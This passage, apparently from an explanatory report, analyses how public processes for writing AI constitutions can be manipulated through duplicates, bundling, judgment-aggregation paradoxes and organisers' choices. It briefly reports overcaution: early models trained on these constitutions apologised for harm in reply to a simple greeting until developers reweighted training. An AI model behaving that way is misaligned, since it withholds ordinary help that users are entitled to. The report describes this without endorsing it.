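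They illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an answer 0.1 away from the third corner changes the weights as follows:

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The original and its near-copy now have a combined weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the effect on the scores approaches zero as the copy gets closer to the original. But a manipulator could choose how close to make the copy, and would gain more by making the versions less alike.

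To test the method, they used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained reward models on two datasets, one with added near-duplicates and one without. Adding the near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the scores under the weighted method.

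This example used one prompt and simulated readers, and was chosen to show the problem. Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common near-duplicates are in real data. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, whereas in practice people may see each answer only once. The work is about duplicate answers, but a developer could weight principles similarly, so that five paraphrases would influence training little more than one. The software would need a good measure of similarity, because "always obey the law" and "never obey the law" differ by only one word.

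### Removing duplicates

Organisers can also remove duplicates from the list. This cuts the weight of an idea that appears five times among 54 principles from 9.3% back to 2%. It stops one proposer from filling the list with paraphrases, but it can also leave a large group of people who proposed the same idea with very little weight.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with 100 people and ten places, the 60 privacy supporters have ten versions of a single idea, while the 40 free-speech supporters have ten different ideas. The next table shows what the privacy supporters get under four procedures.

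| Procedure | Places for the 60 | Share of training comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* approval, duplicates kept | 10 | 100% |
| Top-*k* approval, duplicates removed | 1 | 10% |
| Equal Shares, duplicates kept | 6 | 60% |
| Equal Shares, duplicates kept, but training draws an idea first and then a wording | 6 | 20% |

Under Equal Shares, a large group can legitimately use its share on several versions of one idea. Removing duplicates, or drawing an idea first and then its wording, cuts that share. Organisers who combine these safeguards could unintentionally give 60% of the participants 10% or 20% of the influence. Removing duplicates makes sense if a constitution should cover each idea once, but not if it should reflect how many people hold each view.

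One solution would be to keep a single version and weight it in training according to its support. The privacy principle would then appear once but govern 60% of the comparisons, and its supporters would have no reason to split it. But a single sentence would then govern most of the training, including many comparisons to which it is barely relevant.

If moderators remove paraphrases of "be honest", a proposer can instead submit "admit uncertainty", "correct your mistakes" and "do not flatter the user". These are different principles, and a model may need all of them, but together they give honesty as much space as the paraphrases would have. This makes splitting hard to distinguish from flooding the process with distinct proposals.

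A stricter filter would catch more of these variants but would also remove more statements that deserve separate votes. The 275 statements in Collective Constitutional AI form 37,675 pairs. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 377 false alarms, each of which somebody would have to decide.

Removal also allows a new attack. A participant who dislikes a popular statement can submit a weaker version of it and hope that moderators keep hers instead. Organisers could prevent this by letting participants choose between the versions, as composition consistency suggests. On a platform like Polis, they would have to show both versions to the same people, because few participants would otherwise see both.

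## Grouping principles together

When participants have to accept or reject several principles together, whoever groups them can sometimes get principles accepted that most participants oppose, or keep out principles that most support. This can happen even if everyone votes honestly.

### The Ostrogorski paradox

Suppose five people consider three principles for a model: "use humour", "give political opinions" and "remember past conversations".

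| | Humour | Political opinions | Memory | All three as a package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | No | No | No | No |
| Voter 2 | No | No | No | No |
| Voter 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Fails 2–3 | Passes 3–2 |

Each principle fails when voted on separately. But if the organiser offers all three as a package, and people accept a package when they like most of it, the package passes. This is because Voters 1 and 2 hold six of the nine negative opinions in the table but have only two of the five votes on the package.

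*Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the Ostrogorski paradox with this pattern of votes, which comes from a 1999 article by Levmore. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the name to Rae and Daudt, who in 1976 described elections in which a majority supports a party even though, on most issues, a majority disagrees with it.

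Bundling can also defeat popular principles. If we swap every yes and no in the table, each principle passes on its own by three to two, but the package fails by three to two. This second case is Anscombe's paradox, in which most people disagree with most of the majority's decisions. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) discuss it in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*.

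### When an organiser can pass everything

Alon and colleagues studied how much an organiser can achieve by choosing the bundles. In their model, each voter supports or opposes each issue, considers all issues equally important, and judges each one separately. The organiser wants every issue to pass and divides the issues into bundles of any size, including single issues. A voter approves a bundle if she supports at least half of the issues in it, and the bundle passes if at least half of the voters approve it.

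A bundle can pass only if at least half of the voters each support at least half of the principles in it. So if fewer than a quarter of all the voters' opinions on individual principles are favourable, no division into bundles can get every principle passed.

To find out how often an attack is possible, the researchers let every voter support every issue with the same probability *p*, independently of all other opinions. The result changes sharply at one half:

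- If *p* is above one half, a single bundle containing everything almost certainly passes once there are many voters or many issues.
- If *p* is exactly one half, some division into bundles almost always passes everything once there are many issues.
- If *p* is below one half, almost certainly no bundle passes, not even a single issue, once there are many voters. The number of voters must also be much larger than the logarithm of the number of issues, which is easy to satisfy in a large public process.

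Bundling magnifies any existing majority. The next table shows the effect on the chance that a voter supports more than half of the principles in a bundle.

| Issues in the bundle | *p* = 40% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 75 | 4% | 50% | 96% |

When average support is exactly one half, the organiser has to choose the bundles carefully. Alon and colleagues take issues that are slightly less popular than average and group them in threes. Some of these groups pass because their supporters happen to overlap in the right way. All the other issues go into one large bundle. Since the groups that passed took out some of the less popular issues, average support in the large bundle is slightly above one half, and it passes too. Yes and no are interchangeable when average support is one half, so an organiser could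 use the same method to get any combination of accepted and rejected issues.

The result for *p* below one half depends on how a voter who supports exactly half of a bundle votes. Alon and colleagues count such a voter as approving the bundle, which can let pairs of unpopular issues pass. If 40% of voters support each of two issues independently, 64% support at least one of them and would approve the pair. The result holds if every bundle has an odd number of issues, or if evenly divided voters reject the bundle or toss a coin.

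### Why real opinions differ from the model

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that a participant's view on privacy reveals nothing about her view on surveillance, and the single value of *p* means that all statements are equally popular. Neither was true of Collective Constitutional AI, where the software found two groups of like-minded people and some statements were much more popular than others.

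Bundling can become more or less effective when people's opinions on the different principles are related. If the same 40% of people support all three principles in a bundle, the bundle also gets 40%, and the organiser gains nothing. But suppose 1,000 people hold the opinions in the first table, with 200 people for each row. Each principle has only 400 supporters, yet 600 people approve the bundle. If support for each principle were independent of support for the others, only about 350 would. An organiser can succeed with principles that most people oppose if each person who likes some of them likes most of them.

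The theorem also concerns simple majorities, whereas a statement in Collective Constitutional AI needed about 85% agreement in each of two opinion groups. At that cut-off, a bundle can fail even when a majority supports it, and the result depends heavily on how people judge a statement with several parts. The table shows two examples, assuming independent opinions and the same level of support in both groups.

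| Support for the three parts | If people agree when they like at least two parts | If people agree only when they like all three |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80% and 80% | 90% agree: passes | 51% agree: fails |
| 95%, 95% and 20% | 92% agree: passes | 18% agree: fails |

In the first example, three fairly popular ideas pass as a package, though each would miss the cut-off alone. The second example resembles a rider, an unrelated clause that legislators attach to a popular bill. "Be honest, protect privacy and never criticise a government" fits easily within Polis's limit of 140 characters. But if participants insist on liking every part, bundling can only reduce support. Real participants may instead judge a bundle by the one part they feel strongly about and ignore the other two.

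A participant also has less power than the organiser in Alon and colleagues' model. She can add a package to the list of statements, but cannot stop others from submitting its parts separately. She might therefore get an unpopular idea accepted as part of a package, but could not use one to keep popular ideas out. An organiser can do both, and can also merge statements after the vote, when participants can no longer object.

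### When bundles help and when they harm

Bundles can be useful. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) compares them to ordering a pizza for a group. Voting on every topping takes time, while a choice between all the toppings and none takes one vote. If everyone is vegetarian, a single vote on all the meat toppings gives the same result as separate votes.

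To measure the cost of bundling, they gave each voter one point for every decision she agreed with, subtracted one for every decision she disagreed with, and averaged the points over all voters and issues. A score of 1 means that everyone got everything they wanted. If opinions are random and evenly divided, the expected score for a single bundle is about

2 / (π√(*nm*)),

where *n* is the number of voters and *m* is the number of issues. With 101 of each, this is about 0.006. Separate votes would score about 0.08, or roughly 13 times as much. A random bundle is therefore slightly better than nothing for the group, but wastes most of the benefit of voting. Randomly dividing it into *k* smaller bundles of similar size multiplies the expected score by about √*k*, as long as the bundles do not become too small.

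The vote on a bundle also reveals very little about support for the individual issues in it. In one of their examples, seven voters unanimously reject a bundle of nine issues, although seven of the issues each have majority support. Each voter opposes the bundle because they support only four of the nine issues. Seven voters supporting four issues each makes 28 expressions of support, just enough to give seven issues four supporters each.

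Even unanimous approval of a whole constitution can show little about support for each principle. Suppose 1,001 people all approve a constitution of 75 principles because each likes at least 38 of them. By Jones and colleagues' formula, this guarantees majority support for only two of the 75. Far more would probably have majority support in practice, but the vote would not show which ones. A public vote on a long explanatory text, such as the ones Anthropic and OpenAI now use, would have the same weakness.

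An organiser who knows everyone's opinions can group issues in a way that does much more damage than a random grouping. When Jones and colleagues generated random opinions on 13 issues and searched every division into odd-sized bundles, they almost always found a division that decided more than two thirds of the issues against the majority. Alon and colleagues describe an exact parallel with gerrymandering, the manipulation of electoral districts. Issues take the place of voters, and bundles take the place of districts.

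Jones and colleagues also found that the attack works on real opinions, even though these are not independent. They took answers to 11 policy questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey and formed 1,000 imaginary committees, each with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and 11 others. For every committee, they found bundles that decided most of the issues against the majority, usually seven or eight of the 11. In the most extreme case, the majority got its way on only one issue.

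This test favoured the attacker because the researchers had dropped the four questions on which people agreed most and gave the attacker complete information. Even the organisers of a constitution process have only some of this information, because participants vote on a small share of the statements. The researchers also excluded anyone who was neutral on any of the remaining questions, which cut the sample from about 8,300 people to 844.

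The statements that reach a constitution are also far less divisive than these policy questions. Baharav and colleagues extend Wagner's rule that a majority cannot reject a bundle if its parts average at least three-quarters support. The statements accepted in Collective Constitutional AI had about 85% agreement or more, assuming two groups of equal size. An organiser could not have defeated them in a majority vote by bundling them together, but might have by adding enough unpopular statements.

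### Merging principles that would win anyway

A proposer might also merge several of her own popular principles into one. Faliszewski and Talmon ask when this is safe in participatory budgeting. Suppose several winning projects have exactly the same supporters, and someone merges them into one project with the same total cost and supporters. A voting rule has merging monotonicity if the merged project always wins.

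By their count, five of the nine rules they examined have this property. They use an example with a budget of 4 to show how others fail:

| Project | Cost | Voters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 1 each | All three |
| *d* and *e* | 2 each | Two of the three |

A rule that maximizes total approvals funds *a*, *b* and *c*, which have nine approvals between them. If their proposer merges them, the new project costs 3 and has only three approvals. The rule then funds *d* and *e* instead, which have four approvals between them and use the whole budget.

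Faliszewski and Talmon also list the rule that funds the most approved projects first as failing, but the example does not show this. The merged project still has more approvals than *d* or *e*, so this rule would fund it first. More generally, merging winners with the same supporters cannot hurt them under this rule unless there are ties, because the projects ahead of them stay the same.

These results apply when the constitution has a word limit and the merged principle is as long as its parts combined. If the limit is instead on the number of principles, merging three principles into one also frees two places for others. The disadvantage for the proposer is that the merged principle governs only about a third as many comparisons in training as three separate ones would. When one answer fits the first part of the merged principle better and the other fits the second part, the feedback model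 also has to weigh the two parts against each other.

### Separate votes on each part

The obvious remedy is a separate vote on each part, known in parliamentary procedure as division of the question. The Computational Democracy Project similarly advises Polis moderators to reject a statement that contains more than one idea, break it up and submit the parts as new statements. In its example, one statement combines a proposal to treat opioid use as a health emergency with a proposal to imprison doctors who overprescribe. If a participant disagrees, nobody can tell which proposal she dislikes.

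One practitioner in the Polis Exploration group's *Polis experiment lessons* also recommends separating such comments so that more people answer yes or no instead of passing. The notes describe a heavy burden on the people who prepare statements and start the discussion.

Dividing statements would also give participants more to do. If each of the 275 statements in Collective Constitutional AI had contained three ideas, dividing them would have produced 825 statements. With the same total number of votes, the average would have fallen from 139 votes per statement to 46, making each result easier to manipulate.

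Dividing only some of the bundles can make matters worse. Jones and colleagues describe seven people voting on 15 issues. Three people support only seven of the first eight issues, another three support only seven others, and one supports everything. The table below uses a slightly simpler version with 14 issues, in which voters reject a bundle if they support exactly half of it.

| | First seven issues | Last seven issues | All 14 together |
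|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Yes | No | No |
| Three others | No | Yes | No |
| One person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 4–3 | Passes 4–3 | Fails 1–6 |

Here both halves pass although the whole fails, and voting on each issue separately would give the same results as voting on the halves. But partial division can also give the wrong result on every issue. In another of their examples, with 13 voters and 21 issues, somebody puts the 11 issues with majority support in one bundle and the other ten in a second. The first bundle fails with two supporters, and the second passes with ten. In simulations with random opinions, dividing a bundle in two at random reversed every decision between 3% and 9% of the time.

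Elections for office also bundle issues, because voters have to choose between candidates with positions on many subjects. *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) shows, with important caveats, how separate public votes on single issues can bring policy closer to what citizens want. In *Why Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Is Bad for Democracy*, Jones and Christakis (2025) apply their own research to a plan to combine immigration, energy and tax measures in a single US law.

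Voting on each principle separately has a drawback too. In the swapped version of the first table, separate votes accept all three principles, but three of the five people dislike most of the resulting list and would vote against it if the organiser asked them to approve it. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), such a rejection is always possible unless the number of voters or issues is small. The three-quarters rule prevents it for lists of very popular principles.

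Baharav and colleagues show that the conflict can be worse when people disagree about which issues matter most. If everyone gives the issues the same weights, there is always a list that avoids majority opposition and matches the separate votes on issues that carry more than half of the total weight. If people use even two different sets of weights, every list that avoids majority opposition may be very far from the results of the separate votes.

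### A rule and its exception

Some principles belong together. Suppose all participants want a model to keep conversations private, but 60% want an exception for threats of violence. If the organisers hold separate votes with a cut-off of 85%, the rule enters the constitution without the exception that most participants wanted.

Listing the rule and its exception as separate principles would not fully solve the problem. Constitutional AI draws one principle for each comparison, so the model would learn from the rule in some comparisons and from the exception in others. Other methods give a language model the whole constitution and ask it to judge. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that this judge decides which principle takes precedence, because the constitution does not specify this. The paper proposes a test that keeps the principles fixed and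 changes how they are combined, for example by majority or in order of priority. If the decisions differ, the written constitution leaves too much open.

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' views on logically connected claims. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that Constitutional AI moves the problem of collective choice into this field, where an important question is whether the combined views are consistent.

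Suppose three people agree that a model should report threats of violence if, and only if, two claims are true:

- **Reliability.** The model can reliably tell whether a threat is serious.
- **Priority.** Preventing violence matters more than confidentiality.

| | Reliability | Priority | Report threats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
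| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on the reasons, it accepts both, which implies that the model should report threats, but if it votes directly on the conclusion, it decides that the model should not. Voting separately on all three questions therefore produces a contradiction, even though each person's views are consistent. This is called the discursive paradox. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) illustrates it with a committee deciding whether a lecturer deserves tenure.

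Voting on the reasons also invites manipulation. Omar does not want the model to report threats. If he falsely denies that the model can recognise serious threats, he and Ruth defeat the first claim, and the exception fails. Ruth could also defeat the exception by falsely voting against the second claim. In a direct vote on the exception, neither has a reason to lie.

### Which rules resist manipulation

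Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group's decision on a claim can sometimes change it to match her own view by misreporting her views, possibly on other claims. They prove that a rule is safe from this exactly when it has two properties, provided it accepts every possible combination of consistent and complete individual views:

- **Independence.** The group's decision on each claim depends only on people's votes on that claim.
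- **Monotonicity.** An extra vote for a claim never causes the group to reject it.

Voting on the reasons violates independence, because the group's decision on the exception depends on votes about reliability and priority. Separate majority votes satisfy both properties but can produce contradictions.

This conflict has no good solution for a large class of connected claims, including reasons and a conclusion like those in the example. Suppose a rule always gives a consistent and complete set of decisions, and people's votes can make the group accept or reject any claim that logic alone doesn't settle. Dietrich and List prove that such a rule can be manipulated unless it is a dictatorship. Their theorem resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but it concerns views about connected claims instead of rankings of options.

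A person who can manipulate a vote has a reason to do so only if they care about the result. Dietrich and List show that voting on the reasons is strategyproof if participants care only about which reasons the group accepts. If they care only about the conclusion, everyone who rejects it can safely vote against every reason, while everyone who accepts it already supports them all. The vote on each reason then becomes a vote on the conclusion, so the result is the same as if the group had voted on the conclusion directly.

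This could happen only if Omar and Ruth cared little about the reasons. Participants writing a constitution may well care about them, because a principle about reliability could affect how a model behaves in many other situations.

One way to avoid contradictions is to require a larger majority. Dietrich and List give the condition that a claim needs more than

*n* − *n*/*z*

votes, where *n* is the number of voters and *z* is the size of the largest set of claims that contradict each other only when all of them are present. In the example, *z* is 4 if people also vote on how the reasons lead to the conclusion, so each claim needs more than three quarters of the votes.

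Collective Constitutional AI used a higher cut-off, about 85%. If everyone had voted on every statement and held consistent views, it would have taken at least seven accepted statements to produce a contradiction. This isn't strictly guaranteed, because each participant saw only a small share of the statements. A high cut-off also leaves gaps. For example, the two opposed seed statements about the common good and individual liberty both failed to reach it.

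Majority voting also avoids contradictions if the organisers can line people up in a single order so that, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. Maya, Omar and Ruth cannot be lined up this way. Dietrich and List mention the hypothesis that discussion can bring a group closer to such an order, even if its members still disagree.

### Weights and priorities

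Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. This would matter if participants could decide how much weight each principle gets in training. Suppose three people propose percentages that have to add up to 100:

| | Honesty | Privacy | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
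| Person 2 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Person 3 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

Nobody can move a single median closer to her own view by lying, but the medians add up to only 90. If the organiser scales them up to 100, each principle gets a third of the weight. But if Person 1 lies and reports 90, 10 and 0, the medians become 30, 10 and 30, and after scaling, honesty gets 43% instead of 33%. This helps her if she cares most about honesty, although brevity gains just as much.

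The 2026 theorem shows that no other method fully solves the problem. It applies whenever three or more questions constrain each other, as these percentages do. In such cases, no rule can prevent manipulation while also accepting all consistent individual answers, always giving a consistent result, treating all participants equally, and favouring neither of two sets of answers when the group is divided between them. Dietrich and List still consider the median a fairly good method because it resists manipulation and extreme answers, even though its results can be inconsistent.

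Organisers could instead ask people to rank principles by priority. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) treats this as a special case of judgment aggregation and considers a weaker requirement than the one from 2007. It assumes that each person wants the group's ranking to differ from her own on as few pairs as possible. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the fewest such differences in total across all participants. With suitable tie-breaking, it is strategyproof in this sense for up to three principles, but not for four or more.

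### Voting on cases

A constitution process could also ask people to decide particular cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests adding this to the platform used for Collective Constitutional AI. The software would generate sample cases from the principles that participants choose or write. It would then show cases involving several principles to people who had chosen different ones. If they agreed on the outcome, the organisers could use their decision without settling which principle justified it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorised".

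A vote on a single case resembles the direct vote on whether to report threats, in which neither Omar nor Ruth had a reason to lie. But the vote does not show which reason the model should learn. If models became better at recognising serious threats, Ruth would no longer object to reporting, but Omar still would. The same vote against reporting could therefore support two different principles, and whoever wrote the constitution would have to choose between them.

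## What organisers and their language models decide

Organisers can change a constitution even if every participant proposes and votes honestly. They decide who takes part, which statements go to the vote, how many win and how the final text reads. Somebody has to make these decisions, so making them is not a sign of bad faith. But some of these decisions could have changed the result of Collective Constitutional AI far more than any one participant could.

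### The standard forms of control

Voting theorists usually study control in elections with a single winner. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organiser may add, delete or partition either the candidates or the voters. Control is constructive if the organiser wants to make a particular candidate win, and destructive if the organiser wants to stop one from winning. Theorists count 44 standard types, including further variations such as different ways of treating ties. Most have a counterpart in a constitution process.

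| Form of control | What the organiser does | Similar decision in a constitution process |
|---|---|---|
| Adding options | Puts extra candidates on the ballot | Writing seed statements |
| Deleting options | Takes candidates off the ballot | Moderating submissions |
| Adding voters | Brings in extra voters | Choosing whom to recruit |
| Deleting voters | Excludes some voters | Screening people, or discarding their votes afterwards |
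| Partitioning options | Splits the candidates and holds a preliminary round before the final | Filtering drafts before the public sees them |
| Partitioning voters | Splits the voters into two groups, which send their winners to a final | Scoring opinion groups separately |

The match is loose for partitioning voters, because the opinion groups on Polis do not send winners to a final.

Huang and colleagues considered recruiting through social media adverts, their own networks, or groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning before they chose a sample of US adults. Each option would have produced a different electorate. They also removed some invalid participants from the data, which is normal practice, but even a few removals can change the result. If 59 of the 70 voters in each of two opinion groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.710, just below the cut-off of 0.723. Removing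 one dissenter from each group raises the score to 0.731, and the statement passes. Nothing suggests that the organisers removed anyone for this reason, and organisers can rule it out by fixing the criteria for removal before they see any votes.

The standard types leave out several decisions that matter for a constitution, including how many statements win and how the organisers word them. The platform's designers also have some influence, because their software determines which statements people see most often (Small et al., 2021).

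### Removing three quarters of the submissions

Moderators removed 852 of the 1,127 submissions to Collective Constitutional AI. Many of these decisions must have been easy, since the criteria covered duplicates and nonsense, but others required more judgement. The organisers excluded statements about what the product can do rather than how it should behave. One of the examples they gave after moderation was a request that the AI take its information from the most up-to-date database. Yet the final constitution favours responses that are "as smart as possible", "more convenient" and "most creative", which a stricter moderator might also have classed as product features.

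As a precaution, the organisers based their criteria on existing guidelines for Polis. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, so the company that would train the model did not choose which statements to delete.

### A cut-off among near-equals

The organisers based the length of the public constitution on Anthropic's own constitution, in which they had counted 95 distinct ideas. Huang and colleagues explain that they did not plan to change the training method and thought it more likely to work on a list of similar length and density. Two people independently divided the public statements into ideas and settled their differences by consensus.

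A slightly lower cut-off would have made the constitution noticeably longer. The organisers' table of mergers shows 72 statements becoming 34 principles. If the table is complete and each of the other 41 principles came from a single statement, about 113 of the 275 statements passed the cut-off of 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so about 137 statements scored above that, and roughly 24 of them missed the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 0.70 would have let those 24 in, adding about 16 principles if the organisers had merged them at the same rate as the others.

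These statements narrowly missed the cut-off. If two groups agree equally, a score of 0.70 means 83.7% agreement in each and 0.723 means 85.0%, a difference of less than one vote per group if each group cast 70 votes. The standard error of a score near the cut-off, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is about 0.05, more than twice the gap between these scores. With a second sample of participants, some of these statements could easily have passed, and some that passed could have failed.

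The organisers' count of ideas also affected how many statements passed. There were about 1.2 accepted statements for every distinct idea, so if the organisers had counted 100 ideas in Anthropic's list instead of 95, about six more statements would have passed. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of matching the list's 58 principles, which would have made the public constitution 17 principles shorter.

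An organiser who had already seen the scores could choose whichever reasonable rule produced the list they preferred. Copying the length of an existing constitution is somewhat arbitrary, but at least that length does not depend on what the public statements say. This rule protects against bias only if the organisers commit to it before they see the votes.

Huang and colleagues also mention the option of having no cut-off and choosing statements for training at random, weighted according to their scores. A statement at 0.70 would then count almost as much as one at 0.723. However, the average score was 0.64, so the 162 or so statements that missed the cut-off would have been used for between 38% and 54% of the comparisons. Those statements include the two opposed seed statements on individual liberty and the common good.

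The estimate of 113 also gives a rough measure of the moderators' power. About 41% of the statements that survived moderation passed the cut-off. If the moderators mistakenly removed ten statements as popular as the ones they kept, about four would otherwise have entered the constitution.

### Wordings that nobody voted on

After the vote, the organisers merged similar statements. One participant had written "AI should assist users with their questions, providing thoughtful and truthful answers", and another "The AI should work to help us with information in an honest manner". The organisers combined them into a principle that favours assisting users and providing information in the "most thoughtful, truthful, and honest manner". Participants had voted on the original statements but not on the combined principle.

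In this example, the meaning hardly changes. Other mergers altered it slightly:

- Three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle that also covers encouraging sexism, which none of the three mentioned.
- Three statements called for information on all sides of a question, and two of them referred to politics. The merged principle refers to "all sides of a situation".
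- One statement asked the AI to "show concern for all" and stick to facts. Only the part about facts survived the merger.

Merging also changed how often each theme would come up in training, assuming training draws every principle with equal probability. The next table compares the 113 accepted statements with the 75 final principles.

| Theme | Statements | Principles | Share of draws before merging | Share after merging |
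|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, factuality and honesty | 13 | 8 | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| Objectivity or lack of bias | 10 | 4 | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Accessibility for people with disabilities | 3 | 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Statements left unmerged | 41 | 41 | 36.3% | 54.7% |

Honesty kept nearly all of its share because the organisers left several of its statements separate. Objectivity lost about 40% of its share, and accessibility lost half. The unmerged statements gained the most. For example, the principles favouring the "most worthwhile" and "least scary" responses now each count as much as the three accessibility statements combined.

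The organisers merged statements to keep duplicates from adding weight, and they published their data and code. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that merging and rewording statements can weaken the claim that the principles represent public opinion, and they recommend testing how much the results depend on these steps. One such test would be to have a second team write a constitution from the same statements and compare it with the first.

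The organisers considered quoting public statements word for word instead of rewording them. They would have put each statement into a fixed template that would instruct the model to choose the response most consistent with it. They decided against this because the template differed from the style of principle they knew worked in training.

### OpenAI's questions and its interpreter

OpenAI influenced its 2025 exercise from the start by selecting the prompts and generating the four answers to each. Three of the answers were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions. If none of the four expressed a participant's view, she could convey it only in her written explanation or in a rubric of her own.

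The choice of prompts also affected the finding that participants agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time. OpenAI found that the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Suppose agreement were 65% on these topics and 95% on everything else. Overall agreement would be 80% if half the prompts were on these topics, 92% if a tenth were, and 68% if nine tenths were.

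The 80% also depends on the reasoning model that ranked answers according to the Spec. Many rules in the Spec are open to interpretation, such as the rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. If the ranking model interprets a vague rule as participants would like, no disagreement appears and OpenAI has no reason to clarify the rule, even though another model might interpret it differently. OpenAI notes that it trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretations.

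In the automated method, the same model's rankings also determined which amendments survived, so OpenAI warns that a different model could produce different changes. The method that began with a human researcher caught some things the automated one missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

A ranking on its own often fits several rules. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who complains of "a flurk in my glooben". Two answers politely ask what this means, and a reviewer prefers the longer one. The reviewer explained that the shorter answer seemed dismissive, but the ranking alone could also suggest that people want more detail. OpenAI also collected explanations, which helps, but somebody still has to decide whether comments on individual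 conversations justify a general rule. OpenAI acknowledges that this is "not an exact science". It has published the participants' responses, so outsiders can try the analysis with another model.

### Should the developer have a veto?

OpenAI's internal review gave the company a veto over every proposed change. The main argument for such a veto is that some dangers do not show up in individual conversations. A participant may reasonably see no harm in a model writing one persuasive political message for a particular reader, but the same permission could let someone send millions of them. OpenAI adds that participants judged behaviour in isolation, for instance considering erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on a model. The company may also know that a model cannot follow a proposed rule, perhaps because the model can't reliably infer a user's intent.

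A veto can also limit the damage from manipulation. If an organised group gets a dangerous principle through the vote, the developer can still refuse to use it. A sample of 1,000 people also cannot speak for everyone a model might affect.

The main argument against a veto is that it gives the developer back the power that public input was supposed to share. Anthropic began its experiment partly because of the "outsized role" that developers play in choosing a model's values. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company rejected a principle because it was dangerous or because it was bad for business, especially if the same review considers both safety and product plans, as OpenAI's did. A company could also remove whatever it disliked from a constitution and still present it as the public's choice. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that a fair process should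 not give one party an arbitrary advantage.

The case for a veto is strong for harms that appear only at scale, but much weaker for matters of taste, such as how friendly a model should be.

A developer's veto is more powerful if the organisers fill the places it frees with the next-ranked statements. Suppose the top 75 statements win and the developer wants the one ranked 78th. It can bring that statement in by vetoing three winners. If the vetoed places stay empty, the developer can only keep principles out.

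Publishing rejected proposals and the reasons for rejecting them makes a veto easier to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws a similar lesson from criticism of AI-assisted deliberation, arguing that people should be able to trace, contest and reshape how a final statement represents their contributions, not just approve it. OpenAI did part of this by publishing information about the changes it set aside as well as those it adopted, but it did not ask participants about the final proposals.

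Even without a formal veto, a developer can weaken a constitution during training. Anthropic's first attempts at training on the two constitutions produced models so cautious that they might answer "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data, the part of training that uses the constitution. It had a good reason and relied on human evaluations, but participants did not vote on the change, which affected how much all 75 principles counted.

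A community can avoid the developer's veto by training an open model itself. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* is a framework for doing this with Polis and group-aware consensus. But somebody in the community must still run the process, and training is difficult. *Collective Constitutional AI* says its models probably could not have been trained without close help from the method's original developers.

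### When language models draft the principles

Three people could merge 113 statements by hand, but not comments from a million participants. Bell and colleagues designed *Grounded Constitutional AI* for input on that scale. It draws on general statements about how AI should behave and on people's reasons for preferring one answer to another. It works in four steps:

1. **Rephrasing.** A language model turns each comment into one or more principles.
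2. **Clustering.** Software represents each principle as a point in space, with similar principles close together, and groups nearby points.
3. **Summarising.** A language model combines the five most central principles in each cluster into one.
4. **Scoring.** Software ranks the summaries and keeps the best.

In the experiment, five of the ten final principles came from each type of input. Bell and colleagues compared the result with a constitution that a model had inferred from people's choices between answers, without their reasons. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 personally preferred the new constitution. When another 50 people rated the principles individually, the two sets scored about the same. Approval of a whole constitution is weak evidence of support for its individual principles.

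The scoring step does not measure support either. For principles based on reasons, the score reflects how well a principle predicts people's choices. For general statements, it is the average squared distance from the cluster's centre,

(1/*n*) Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*‖²,

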